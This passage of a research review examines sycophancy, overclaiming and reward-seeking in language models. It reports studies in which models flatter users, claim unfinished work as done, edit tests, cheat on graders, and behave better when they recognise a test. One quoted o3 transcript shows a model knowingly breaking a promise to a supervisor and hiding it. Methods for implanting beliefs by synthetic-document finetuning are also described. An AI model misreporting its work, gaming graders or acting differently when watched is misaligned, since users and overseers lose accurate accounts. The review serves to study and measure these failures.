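In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts this episode and cites a 2025 finding by Cheng and colleagues that models endorse either side of a moral conflict, depending on whose perspective they are given. As in the case of the brother and sister, a model that endorses both sides has failed to judge like cases alike. Models can also be sycophantic on questions with right answers. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites 2025 tests on medicine and mathematics in which models were sycophantic in 58.2% of cases. In 14.7% of cases, they abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one after the user disagreed.

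In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) distinguished the influence of a user's political identity on a model from that of the user's stated opinion. They built 450 dilemmas about US policy, each with a short news item containing evidence for both sides, and asked 13 models for an opinion on the item. Some prompts described the user's political group, some stated the user's opinion, and some did both. Three judges placed each response on a scale from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right).

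The group description alone moved all 13 models toward the views they would predict for such a user, by as much as 9 points to the right and 7 to the left. When the prompt contained only an opinion, most models moved toward it. Llama-3.3-70B's shifts for right-leaning and left-leaning opinions differed by 10.3 points, and Qwen3-32B's by 1.1. Kimi-K2.5, one of the models most affected by group descriptions, moved away from stated opinions, so a test that used only stated opinions would have missed its tendency to adapt to the user.

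The judges also recorded how fairly each response treated the disagreement:

| What the prompt revealed about the user | Treated one position as the only defensible one | Left out one side's facts or arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18% | 9% |
| Political group | 30% | 20% |
| Opinion | 38% | 28% |
| Both | 49% | 39% |

So a user who states an opinion is about three times as likely to get an answer that leaves out one side's case. They can notice the omission only by asking again under another identity.

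The experiment's instructions may have encouraged some of this. They said the user had the given background and told the models not to mention it. A model could reasonably have taken this as a request to tailor its answer, and it had no chance to disclose the tailoring. The scores are also rough, since the judges' placements correlated only moderately with people's (0.63) on a sample of 100 responses.

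*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) cites a finding by Törnberg and Schimmel that models show less liberal bias when the prompt identifies the user as conservative. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) cites evidence that larger models and models with more training in following instructions are more sycophantic on subjective questions.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on 3,298 messages in which users made doubtful claims about facts, morals, themselves or their work. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. The rate rose in every model, and the increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference, so the models were responding to the match between the profile and the message.

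Users' openness to disagreement mattered even more. When given no profile of the user, models agreed inappropriately 14.0% of the time with users who seemed open to disagreement and 34.2% of the time with users who did not.

### Can a rubric reward candour?

A rubric lets developers reward qualities that raters might not favour on their own. For the care-home question, it could add a point if the answer includes the strongest reason against its recommendation and deduct one if it calls the matter settled. Supporters of rubrics can accept that training on approval favours agreeable answers and still expect better criteria to favour candid ones. Developers already train models on related qualities, OpenAI on beneficial traits and Anthropic on ethical advice.

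A rubric for an attractive quality can unintentionally reward flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values that seemed likely to cause this, such as supportiveness and empathy, and asked Claude Opus to write a rubric for each, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony nevertheless favoured answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

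For each value, they also wrote a rubric that rewarded its opposite. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model under each of the 40 rubrics and under a neutral one. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% under the rubrics that promoted the values, 37.9% under the neutral rubric and 36.9% under the opposite rubrics. In all 20 pairs, the rubric that promoted a value led to more inappropriate agreement than its opposite. The average gap grew from 0.3 percentage points after 10 training steps to 3.0 after 1,000, when training ended, so longer training might have widened it further.

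The experiment shows that a rubric's wording can move a model in either direction, but it is weak evidence that rubrics produce candour. The opposite rubrics lowered inappropriate agreement by only one point. They also weren't written to reward honesty, and the opposite of supportiveness may just be contrariness. None of the claims in the test was labelled valid, so a model that had learned to challenge everybody would also have looked less sycophantic. When the team picked 20 values at random instead, some of the gaps reversed.

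Even a well-written rubric can reward only what its judge is shown. A model could satisfy a criterion about fairness by ending every answer with a stock sentence saying that others may disagree. A judge that never reads the model's reasoning also can't tell whether the stated reasons produced the advice. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports that the length of the hidden reasoning drifted during training with such a judge. A bonus tied to length drove the reasoning to zero. A target length still shortened it by 60% and lowered the model's score on a mathematics competition by more than 25 points. Mixing in questions with a checker, at 70 judged questions to 30 checked ones, also failed.

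Developers could keep a stock sentence from helping a model by sending the model both the brother's and the sister's versions of the question and deducting points if its recommendations differed. The judge would only have to decide whether the two recommendations matched, not which was better, and that is close to the task on which Su and colleagues found that judges agree with people. But a model could also pass by telling both siblings that it depends on the family, so the rubric would have to require a recommendation or a specific reason for withholding one.

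## Whether models report less honestly where checking is costly

If grading during training shapes a model's honesty, the model should be more candid about work that a program can check than about work that an expert has to assess. Suppose an agent writes a script, which a test suite can check in a minute, and a review of the medical literature, which would take a specialist days to check. If both have gaps, the agent should be more likely to admit the gaps in the script.

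A simple calculation shows why training might have this effect. Suppose a grader gives 1 point to work that looks complete, 0.4 to unfinished work that the agent reports as unfinished, and 0 to work in which it finds a concealed gap. If the grader finds concealed gaps with probability d, concealing a gap earns 1 − d points on average, which is more than admitting it earns if d is below 60%. Concealment earns an average of 0.05 points if the grader finds 95% of concealed gaps, but 0.8 points, twice as much as an admission, if it finds only 20%.

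### Greenblatt's case

In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research found that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 oversold their work, played down problems and claimed to have finished when they clearly hadn't. They did this mostly on tasks that were large, difficult, unlike ordinary software engineering or hard for a program to check. His account rests mostly on his own long use of the models, often on very hard tasks that they worked on for hours without supervision.

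On large tasks with loose instructions, Opus 4.5 regularly skipped parts and then reported success. It typically listed everything it had done, sometimes with checkmarks, and left out the gaps or made them sound minor. It tended to skip the trickier parts, where nobody could see at a glance whether it had finished. In one case, Greenblatt asked it to change how a program ran tasks so that users could interrupt them. The model wrote new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests still passed because they ran the unchanged code, and the model described the leftover functions in its report as a way to preserve compatibility.

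Greenblatt also used separate copies of the model as reviewers. They assessed simple cases reasonably well, but on harder ones the write-ups sometimes persuaded them that failed work had succeeded. This occasionally happened even when he had told a reviewer to look for the exact kind of cheating involved. Runs that cheated and exaggerated achieved less but looked better, so a reviewer's rating could be a poor guide to real progress. A judge that grades such work in training could make the same mistake and reward the exaggeration.

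Greenblatt believes this is roughly what happened. He attributes the behaviour mainly to poor grading of hard-to-check tasks during reinforcement learning, which may have rewarded models for skipping the parts where they might visibly fail and for not mentioning that they had skipped them. He suspects that training rewarded a mix of separate habits that together make the model try to appear successful. He doesn't think the models follow a deliberate plan to deceive.

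Some of his examples don't fit the pattern, because checking the claims required no expert. One agent ran a script to set up new computers, got error messages showing that the script had failed, and reported that the job was done. Anyone who read the output would have spotted the failure. In another case, he required the model to write a sentence before stopping to confirm that it had completed a checklist, and it sometimes wrote the sentence without completing the checklist.

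### Predictions for April 2027

Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that within a year these problems would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer among the main obstacles to using the models. He gave about a 45% chance that they would be almost entirely gone. Both predictions are about tasks that are as hard to check as his were, and as hard for the new models as his were for the old ones. He was more confident that models would stop quitting early than that they would stop overselling.

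He also thought it very likely that similar problems would persist on tasks where experts often disagree and a program can't help. Companies lose customers over failures that customers notice, so he expected companies to fix those first. If he is right, published rates of overclaiming could fall while the hardest misreports to detect remain.

The condition about difficulty makes the predictions hard to test with a fixed benchmark. A task at the limit of Opus 4.5's ability may be easy for a model released a year later, which would then have fewer failures to hide. Testers would have to keep replacing the tasks with harder ones.

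### What critics replied

An employee of an AI laboratory, who considers current models fairly well aligned, questioned the essay's emphasis without disputing its observations. The employee said that the models don't pursue harmful goals across many situations, plot against their own training or strategically cover up mistakes, and that they generally admit mistakes when asked. Greenblatt agreed that they generally admit mistakes when asked but was less sure that they don't strategically cover them up.

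The admissions make the problem easier to manage. When Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 whether it had completed the full instructions, it typically replied at once that it had not. A user can ask this after every task with almost no effort. But the answer helps only with gaps that the model can recognise, and the model had the same information when it wrote its misleading report.

Another critic argued that many of the failures lie on the border between dishonesty and lack of ability, and that companies already have commercial reasons to fix them. A third objected to Greenblatt's remark that he would consider a human colleague who behaved this way pathologically dishonest. This critic replied that one person who repeatedly oversells is dishonest, but a manager who sees a hundred junior employees each make the same mistake once would not call them all dishonest. This is a fair objection to judging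 the model's character by human standards, but the user receives the same misleading reports either way.

Another reply was that claims that are hard to check now can often be checked later. Nobody may be able to grade a business strategy when a model writes it, but six months later some of its predictions will have come true or failed. Developers could collect these results and train on them, but delays and chance would make grading hard, as they do for forecasts.

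One developer's complaint suggests that models don't always report honestly, even when a claim is easy to check. The developer said that several times a week, Opus 4.6 broke something in their code and then claimed that the test had already been failing. The model could have checked by running the test on the earlier version of the code, but it almost never did.

### Reports that contradict the record

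Two studies have since measured misleading reports directly. In *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) present OverclaimBench, a benchmark in which agents review a collection of code or text documents. It compares each agent's final report with the record of what the agent did. They tested 12 agents in five scenarios, one of which involved reviewing proofs.

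In 67.9% of the runs, the agent failed to open at least one file it was supposed to review. In about four out of five of these incomplete runs, the report either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. More than half of all runs therefore ended with a misleading report. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), the accompanying paper, reports that between 59% and 96% of incomplete runs had misleading reports, depending on the model. Runs that overclaimed missed planted defects almost twice as often as runs that covered every file. When agents could delegate work to other agents, they covered more files, but this didn't fix the misleading reports.

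A program can easily check whether an agent opened a file, so these results count against the simplest version of the hypothesis, that models are honest wherever an easy check exists. They are compatible with Greenblatt's explanation, because a check can affect training only if the grader uses it. A grader that reads only the finished review can't tell whether the agent opened every file, even though the record contains that information. If developers began comparing reports with records during training, this kind of overclaiming should fall quickly, though exaggeration about the quality of the review might not.

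These rates are far higher than the rate in Anthropic's session-summary test, where Claude Opus 4.8 left out the failure less than 4% of the time. This may be because a failed test leaves an error message in the record, while an unopened file leaves nothing there for the model to use when it writes its report.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) examines what false reports about code are about. Of the false claims it classifies, 235, or 69.3%, overstated the success of the task. They fall into three types:

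- 110 claimed that the agent had met requirements that were still unfinished.
- 71 promised that the program would behave correctly under some condition that the code didn't handle.
- The remaining 54 inferred from an intermediate result that the code worked.

In one case, an agent's changes passed 225 tests and it reported "Done." But it had uploaded them to a different place from the one the requested pull request used, so the user had not received the work. In another, an agent was asked to replace text boxes with a drop-down menu. It changed one part of the page, confirmed that the program still built without errors and reported that all changes were in place. Separate controls on the same page still used text boxes.

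In both cases, an automatic check had succeeded and the false claim was about something the check didn't cover, which fits the hypothesis. But false claims alone can't show where agents are least honest. If most statements in work reports are about success, most false statements will be too, even if agents are equally reliable on every subject. To compare subjects, researchers would also have to count the true claims about each one.

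### How often agents cheat

Reward hacking differs from false reporting, but an agent that takes a forbidden shortcut and presents the result as ordinary work does both. In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched an independent test of reward hacking as part of its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The test covers 20 models and measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the scenarios use 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times.

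| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The estimates have wide margins of error (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5), so small differences between models mean little. But the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance, which suggests that developers have considerable control over how often their models cheat.

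In one scenario that Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. An average over all 25 scenarios can't show whether models cheat more where such actions are harder to detect. Gray Swan also publishes results for each environment, so other researchers could sort the environments by ease of checking, but the environments may also differ in difficulty.

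Automatic scoring does not always stop models from trying to cheat. According to Faisal, about 1,200 OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity benchmark in July 2026 exchanged more than 70,000 messages looking for ways to deceive its automatic scorer. But in Greenblatt's experience, cheating was much more common when a task was very hard and had no clean automatic score. On some such tasks, he saw Opus 4.6 cheat well over half the time.

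### A model that cheats less when told it is being tested

The pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) reports higher rates in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, using another benchmark, still in development, that gives models tempting opportunities to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%, although the two had tied at 4.1% in Gray Swan's test. The rates and the ranking of the models evidently depend on which scenarios the testers choose.

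Fable 5.2 almost never cheated in most of the benchmark's environments. Automatic graders flagged some of its runs, but its write-ups were so plausible that peralice, a researcher who was specifically looking for cheating, at first suspected the graders of making mistakes. A closer look at the code showed that the model had used slightly different numbers from those it reported, which materially changed what its solution did. Write-ups had misled Greenblatt's reviewers in much the same way.

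In one environment, peralice added a line at the start of the instructions saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The same line made little difference to its predecessor, Fable 5.1, with rates of 57% and 53%. Fable 5.2 also cheated on a task from an ordinary coding benchmark. peralice's impression is that it lies, overclaims and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

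If the result holds up, a model may look more honest in tests it recognises than it is in ordinary use. Anthropic's own audits suggest that models often recognise tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the results for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal activations, and a judge concluded that awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. cheema points out that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or whether it made the behaviour better or worse.

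### Lack of skill can look like dishonesty

Models are also worse at much of the work that is hard to check. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task can be, in human working time, before models stop completing it reliably. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's latest results, published in November 2026. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). When models designed new tests of AI systems, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

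These results are about skill rather than honesty, but they show why Greenblatt's observations are hard to interpret. The share of tasks on which a user receives a misleading report is

(share of tasks with a gap) × (share of those gaps that the report conceals)

Suppose that when a model leaves gaps in its work, it conceals them half the time, whatever the task. If it leaves gaps in 10% of programming tasks and 60% of research tasks, its reports will be misleading on 5% of programming tasks and 30% of research tasks. The model will seem six times less honest about research, even though it is equally likely to disclose gaps in both. OverclaimBench avoids this mistake by reporting how often models leave gaps separately from how often they conceal them.

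Even the share of gaps a model leaves undisclosed can depend on its skill, because it can't disclose a gap it hasn't noticed. A task that is hard for an expert to check is often hard for the model to check too. A model that sincerely overrates a weak analysis will oversell it without hiding anything. By the standard of honesty used throughout this report, that is dishonest only if the model had grounds to know better.

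The answers to Greenblatt's follow-up questions are some evidence that the models did have those grounds. When he asked one model to show him a data set it had built, it presented a neat sample without comment. When he asked whether there were any issues, it immediately pointed out that the questions in the data set gave away part of their own answers. But asking about issues also hints that there are some. Greenblatt mentions a case in which a model, asked to look for issues, kept asking where the issue was when there was none. To know how much an admission means, he would need to ask the same question about sound work and count how often the model invents a fault.

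Task length and lack of training also make it harder to tell whether difficulty of checking is what makes reports less honest. Opus 4.5 often stopped early when it neared the limit on how much text it could handle at once, which happens more on long tasks whether or not they are easy to check. Greenblatt also acknowledges that his tasks were unlike typical use. Developers probably train models less on such tasks, and models may handle them badly for that reason.

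### An experiment that would separate the causes

A fair comparison would use one model and pairs of tasks that are equally long and that the model fails equally often. One task in each pair would be easy to check, and the other would take a lot of work to check. Researchers would need to know about every failure in advance, so they could plant the failures, for example by withholding a document the model needs for its review. They could then compare the share of these failures that the model discloses in each kind of task, counting only those it can identify when asked a neutral question afterwards.

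To test whether grading is the cause, researchers could train two copies of a model on identical tasks, one with a grader that compares the model's report with the full record of its work and one with a grader that reads only the report. If the second copy disclosed fewer failures on new tasks, task difficulty couldn't explain the difference.

Bottman and Oblomkov's logic puzzle experiment comes close to this second design. Models stayed honest when only supported answers earned a reward, but their honesty collapsed when unsupported answers earned enough. This is good evidence that a gap in checking can cause false claims when difficulty stays the same. But the models were small, and they gave verdicts on puzzles instead of reporting on hours of work.

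The added line in peralice's experiment also left the task unchanged, and the experiment shows that a model's behaviour can depend on what it is told about testing. However, the experiment measured cheating in only one environment, and the model was told about a test of its behaviour, not a check of its finished work.

Smyth and colleagues measured what agents reported, and they could establish the truth from the record. Their scenarios covered code, other text and proofs, which differ in more than ease of checking. In a small extension of the study, researchers could give the same agents the same files twice, and tell them in only one version that a program will compare their report with the record. That would show whether expecting a check makes agents report more candidly, but not whether past grading made their reports misleading.

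## Whether training teaches models to follow the grader

An agent that reports more candidly when it expects a check may be trying to pass the check rather than to report truthfully. Suppose two agents each write a script and a review of medical articles. The grader checks their reports on the script against the record of their work, but for the review it reads only the finished text. One agent tries to describe its work accurately, and the other tries to write whatever the grader will reward. Both admit that one of the script's tests failed, but only the first admits that it never opened four of the articles. A developer who read only their reports on the scripts couldn't tell them apart.

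The agent that writes for the grader is a reward-seeker. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what that grader rewards. The team was from OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception. Their definition covers two kinds of model that look the same while a grader is present: one that seeks approval for its own sake, and one that seeks it as a means to something else, such as keeping developers from modifying it.

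A model can reward hack without representing a grader at all. For example, it may just have picked up the habit of marking difficult tests as "skip". In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026), models trained with RLVR on puzzles about finding a general rule listed the answers to individual cases instead, which satisfied a flawed checker. That result shows what the checker reinforced, but not whether the models had any notion of being checked. Conversely, a reward-seeker can behave perfectly well while its grader rewards good behavior, so the low cheating rates that Gray Swan measured in the newest models don't rule out reward-seeking.

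### What models write about graders

Some models mention graders in the reasoning they write before an answer. Højmark and colleagues studied checkpoints (copies saved during training) of OpenAI's o3. A user asked one late checkpoint for an odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt showed that a grader rewarded even ones. The model reasoned about the grader and gave an even number instead.

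On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints reasoned about a grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts and took a final action aimed at one in 39% to 42%. In some transcripts, therefore, they took the action without the reasoning. A model's reasoning can also conflict with its action, so reading the reasoning is a poor way to measure reward-seeking.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

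Højmark and colleagues instead changed what a model believed about its grader and measured how much its behaviour changed. The beliefs had to be false, and some were absurd, such as the belief that OpenAI's executives insist on one kind of quotation mark. A model would probably not believe this if it read it in a prompt, so they did not use the easiest method, which was to state the grader's preference there, much as peralice added a line about a benchmark.

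A model might also think a stated preference is a test. When the team tried stating preferences in the prompt, one model called the grader's preference a trap and sided with OpenAI's leadership. Another sided with the users because it expected graders to reward that, so its reasoning was that of a reward-seeker even though it put users first.

The team therefore trained the beliefs into the model, using a method called synthetic document finetuning:

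1. The researchers describe an imaginary world in which the grader rewards one thing and another party, such as OpenAI's leadership, wants the opposite.
2. A language model extracts facts from the description and expands them into news articles, memos, papers and meeting transcripts, about 4,600 for each party.
3. The researchers train one copy of the model on these documents, in the way that models learn from ordinary text. They train a second copy on documents in which the two parties have swapped preferences.
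4. Both copies do the same tasks, with no mention of the documents, and the researchers compare their behaviour.

The documents describe only what each party rewards or prefers. If they had described AI models obeying the grader, a copy could have imitated those models.

The documents include a second party because of a problem in early trials, which used documents about one party at a time. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership changed its coding style after learning that EU law required it, because it inferred that the leadership would want to follow the law. Similarly, a model trained to please its users might adopt whatever the grader rewards because it assumes users like it too. It can't assume that when the documents give the grader and the users conflicting preferences.

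Let *f* be some feature of the model's code, such as double quotes, and let R be the share of answers that have it. The measure is

gap = R(grader wants *f*, other party wants the opposite) − R(grader wants the opposite, other party wants *f*)

If the first copy uses double quotes in 80% of its answers and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that follows the other party has a negative gap, and one that ignores both parties or weighs them equally has a gap of zero. To average over several features, the team converted each R to log-odds, ln[R/(1 − R)], because a rate near 0% or 100% can't get much closer to that limit. On this scale, a rise from 50% to 60% adds 0.4 and a rise from 89% to 99% adds 2.5.

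To test whether the gap measures what it should, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python exercises, the gap correctly showed which party each version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader. The original gpt-oss-120b also leaned that way, and training moved it towards users, so the method seems more reliable for detecting a change in a model than for ranking which parties a single model tries to please.

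### Coding style over the course of o3's training

The team applied the method to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run that trained o3's capabilities without safety training. They chose three style choices in which neither option is more correct: building a list with a loop or with a compact expression called a comprehension, using single or double quotes, and catching errors or letting the program stop. The four parties were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law, which a coding model should have little reason to care about. Each checkpoint needed 36 finetuned copies, to cover the six possible pairs of parties, three style choices and two directions.

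Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour over each of the other parties grew from the early to the late checkpoints. Gaps in the pairs without the grader changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on the short Python exercises and on a task involving a promise, but results were mixed on a set of ethical dilemmas and on longer programming exercises.

Later checkpoints might simply have absorbed the documents better. The flat results for the other pairs don't rule this out, because a model that weighs users and leadership equally will show no gap however well it has learned their preferences. Højmark and colleagues examined this and several other explanations, including the longer reasoning of later checkpoints, and found that none adequately accounted for the growth.

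### A promise to a supervisor

The team also tested the method on honesty, since using the wrong quotation marks harms nobody. In this task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, but it can't complete the coding assignment without it. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and a leadership that demands honesty, and the other set swapped their roles. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise, with each figure based on about 300 attempts.

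| Belief trained into the model | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | 24% | 9% |
| Gap | 16 points | 78 points |

In one transcript the team selected, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that if it kept its word, the tests would fail and the grader would mark it down. It wrote, "This is explicit deception: a broken promise with the supervisor," but went ahead anyway and never told the user.

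The late checkpoint had broken the promise about as often before it was finetuned on the documents, so the figure of 87% doesn't mean that they taught it to lie. Most of the gap comes from the opposite belief, which nearly ended the lying. The early checkpoint broke its promise less often than before under both beliefs, probably because both sets of documents drew attention to honesty.

The second row of the table shows that when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty, the late checkpoint kept its promise more often than the early one. A developer whose tests gave the model that impression would conclude that training had made it more honest, although its honesty had come to depend far more on what the grader seemed to reward. In a second task, where the model suffers consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator, the gap between grader conditions was also small at the early checkpoint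 and large at the late one.

One contributor to *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* reads o3's behaviour more mildly. He or she thinks that o3 wants to solve the task, and only in certain coding contexts, and doubts that it would tamper with its own reward mechanism if it could. The promise experiment counts against the claim that o3 wants to solve the task. A model with that goal should break its promise whatever the grader rewards, but the rate of broken promises fell to 9% when the grader rewarded honesty, even though the leadership wanted the task done. The experiment has no bearing on the doubt about tampering, because following a grader's preferences is very different from seizing control of the grader.

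### Models trained to cheat

Redwood Research supplied two models it had trained with RLVR on coding tasks graded by unit tests. Both had learned to edit the test files instead of solving the tasks. If this kind of cheating makes a model follow its grader in general, these models should also match the grader's preference between loops and comprehensions, which is unrelated to editing tests.

On the short Python exercises, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version that cheats. For Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model, it rose only from 2 to 15. Redwood already had the impression that gpt-oss-120b became reward-seeking faster and more openly than Kimi, which mildly supports the measure. On the task with the promise, Kimi's gaps were small or negative, with wide margins of error.

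EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* offers separate evidence that cheating generalizes beyond the specific exploits a model is trained on. EleutherAI built a library of coding problems with 26 kinds of exploitable checker. After finetuning, gpt-oss models also cheated more on exploits that were not in their training, whether or not the prompt asked them to cheat.

### What this leaves open about released models

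Højmark and colleagues didn't measure the released version of o3, which OpenAI had trained further. Safety training may have weakened the model's tendency to follow the grader. Or it may have taught the model only that graders reward good conduct, which would produce the same behaviour in most tests. Running the method on checkpoints from before and after safety training could help distinguish these possibilities.

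The 33-point gap in the original gpt-oss-120b is the closest thing to a measurement on a released model, but it concerns comprehensions, not honesty. For Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic found signs of grader awareness in the internal activations of about 5% of sampled training episodes in which neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. For Claude Fable 5, it found that suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training. The Fable 5 result is closer to causal evidence, but neither result shows whether the model would follow the grader or the user if the two disagreed.

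The o3 evidence also comes from a single training run, and mostly from short programming tasks. Longer tasks may be harder to study by implanting facts, because copies of the model that can recite an implanted fact when asked don't always use it in complicated settings. Future models might also detect that a fact was implanted.

### The replication on Olmo 3

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports an attempt to repeat the study on Olmo 3, an open model family from the research institute Ai2. The effect did not appear. Ai2 publishes checkpoints from before and after RLVR, so anyone can examine what that stage changes. vigji did the work during ARENA, a course in AI safety research, and published the code, the documents and every test output.

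The simplest explanation for the difference between the two results is the amount of training. OpenAI almost certainly put far more reinforcement learning into o3 than Ai2 put into Olmo 3, and even o3's gap on honesty was small at the early checkpoint. More RLVR does affect Olmo in a related way. *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* (Bharadwaj and Kirk, 2026) compared two 32-billion-parameter versions that differ only in that one had about three more weeks of RLVR. The one with more training mentioned roughly twice as often that it might be being tested. This doesn't contradict vigji, because a model can recognize a test without trying to satisfy its grader.

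The kind of training may matter as well. Bharadwaj and Kirk found that Olmo's remarks about tests became common during supervised training, fell sharply during preference training, and rose again with RLVR. Earlier training stages could affect how a model responds to RLVR, and so could the quality of the checkers. Redwood's models became much more sensitive to the grader in a set-up that rewarded cheating. When few tests can be exploited, a model may have little reason to distinguish what the grader rewards from what the developer wants. Bad rewards can still affect Olmo models. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, an Olmo model with 7 billion parameters that learned to cheat became one of the most misaligned in the experiment.

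The method may also have failed. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe extensively before they got reliable results, and they warn that a null result on a new model may reflect a poor set-up. vigji's use of adapters, which are small sets of added parameters, is unlikely to explain the null result by itself. The o3 experiments changed the whole model, but Højmark and colleagues also found large gaps when they used adapters on gpt-oss-120b. A better check would be to train a version of Olmo to please its grader, then train it on vigji's documents. If the gap appeared in that version and not in the ordinary model, the null result would be convincing.

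For now, the replication is a good reason not to blame reward-seeking on RLVR itself. The o3 study shows that one large run increased it, but the Olmo result suggests that this isn't inevitable.

### Keeping cheating from spreading

Developers can't always prevent a model from discovering a flaw in a checker, so some try to limit what it learns from the discovery. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes an Anthropic experiment in which researchers gave a model hints about manipulating rewards and then trained it in real programming environments. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to consider harmful goals, cooperate with imagined bad actors and pretend to follow safety rules.

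The remedy, inoculation prompting, is to tell the model during training that exploiting the checker is acceptable. If the instructions forbid cheating while the reward favours it, the model is rewarded for disobeying. If cheating is allowed, the model can earn the reward without disobeying. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, inoculation prompting almost completely eliminated blatant misalignment, and Anthropic already uses it in training Claude. Højmark and colleagues consider it a partial remedy, citing work by Dubiński and colleagues on how common interventions can hide misalignment until some cue in the prompt brings it out. With inoculation prompting, cheating is also still rewarded, so the model may still learn to look for what the grader will accept.

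*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) tries to suppress the cheating itself with a training penalty called PPR. Without PPR, a model trained on coding tasks cheated in 49.8% of cases under the system prompt used in training. With it, cheating fell under all four system prompts tested, and the model kept its gains in accuracy. Strengthening the ordinary KL penalty, which keeps a model close to its starting point, also reduced cheating, but largely by preventing the model from learning. Accuracy stayed within three points of the untrained model's.

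*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that agents from the MiMo family of large language models sometimes repaired a program by finding the published fix online, which passes the tests without showing any skill at repair. The developers rewrote such cases so that the reasoning acknowledges the error and corrects it, then trained the model on the rewritten cases before reinforcement learning. They also searched their environments for exploits in advance and found many that their usual clean-up had missed.

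A lower cheating rate after any of these changes could mean that the model attends less to its grader, or only that it has fewer chances to exploit the grader. Developers could tell which by measuring the grader gap before and after the change. To explain why the model attends to its grader at all, they would need to know which rewards made that trait more common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), published in December with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, proposes a mathematical framework for measuring those pressures during training.

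## Whether honesty learned in one area carries over to others

Developers can grade only a small part of what people ask models to do, so the value of honesty training depends on transfer, meaning that the training also changes behaviour in situations unlike those it used. Honesty might transfer from one subject with an answer key to another, such as from mathematics to trivia, or to a subject without one, such as from trivia to advice about a care home. Developers might also have judges reward honesty directly in conversations about many subjects, and hope that it transfers to situations the judges never graded.

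The evidence that honesty carries over is clearest for subjects with answer keys. Outside their training subject, models trained with RLCR had roughly half the calibration error of models trained with RLVR, and adding unanswerable mathematics problems to training taught models to refuse unanswerable questions about facts. But developers least need honesty to carry over to these subjects, because they could train on them too.

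### Measuring honesty where there is no key

Testers can judge an answer honest only if they can compare it with something, such as the facts or a record of what the model did. If they can make that comparison, the subject is checkable, even if checking takes effort. Studies of whether honesty carries over to subjects that can't be checked therefore use checkable subjects as stand-ins.

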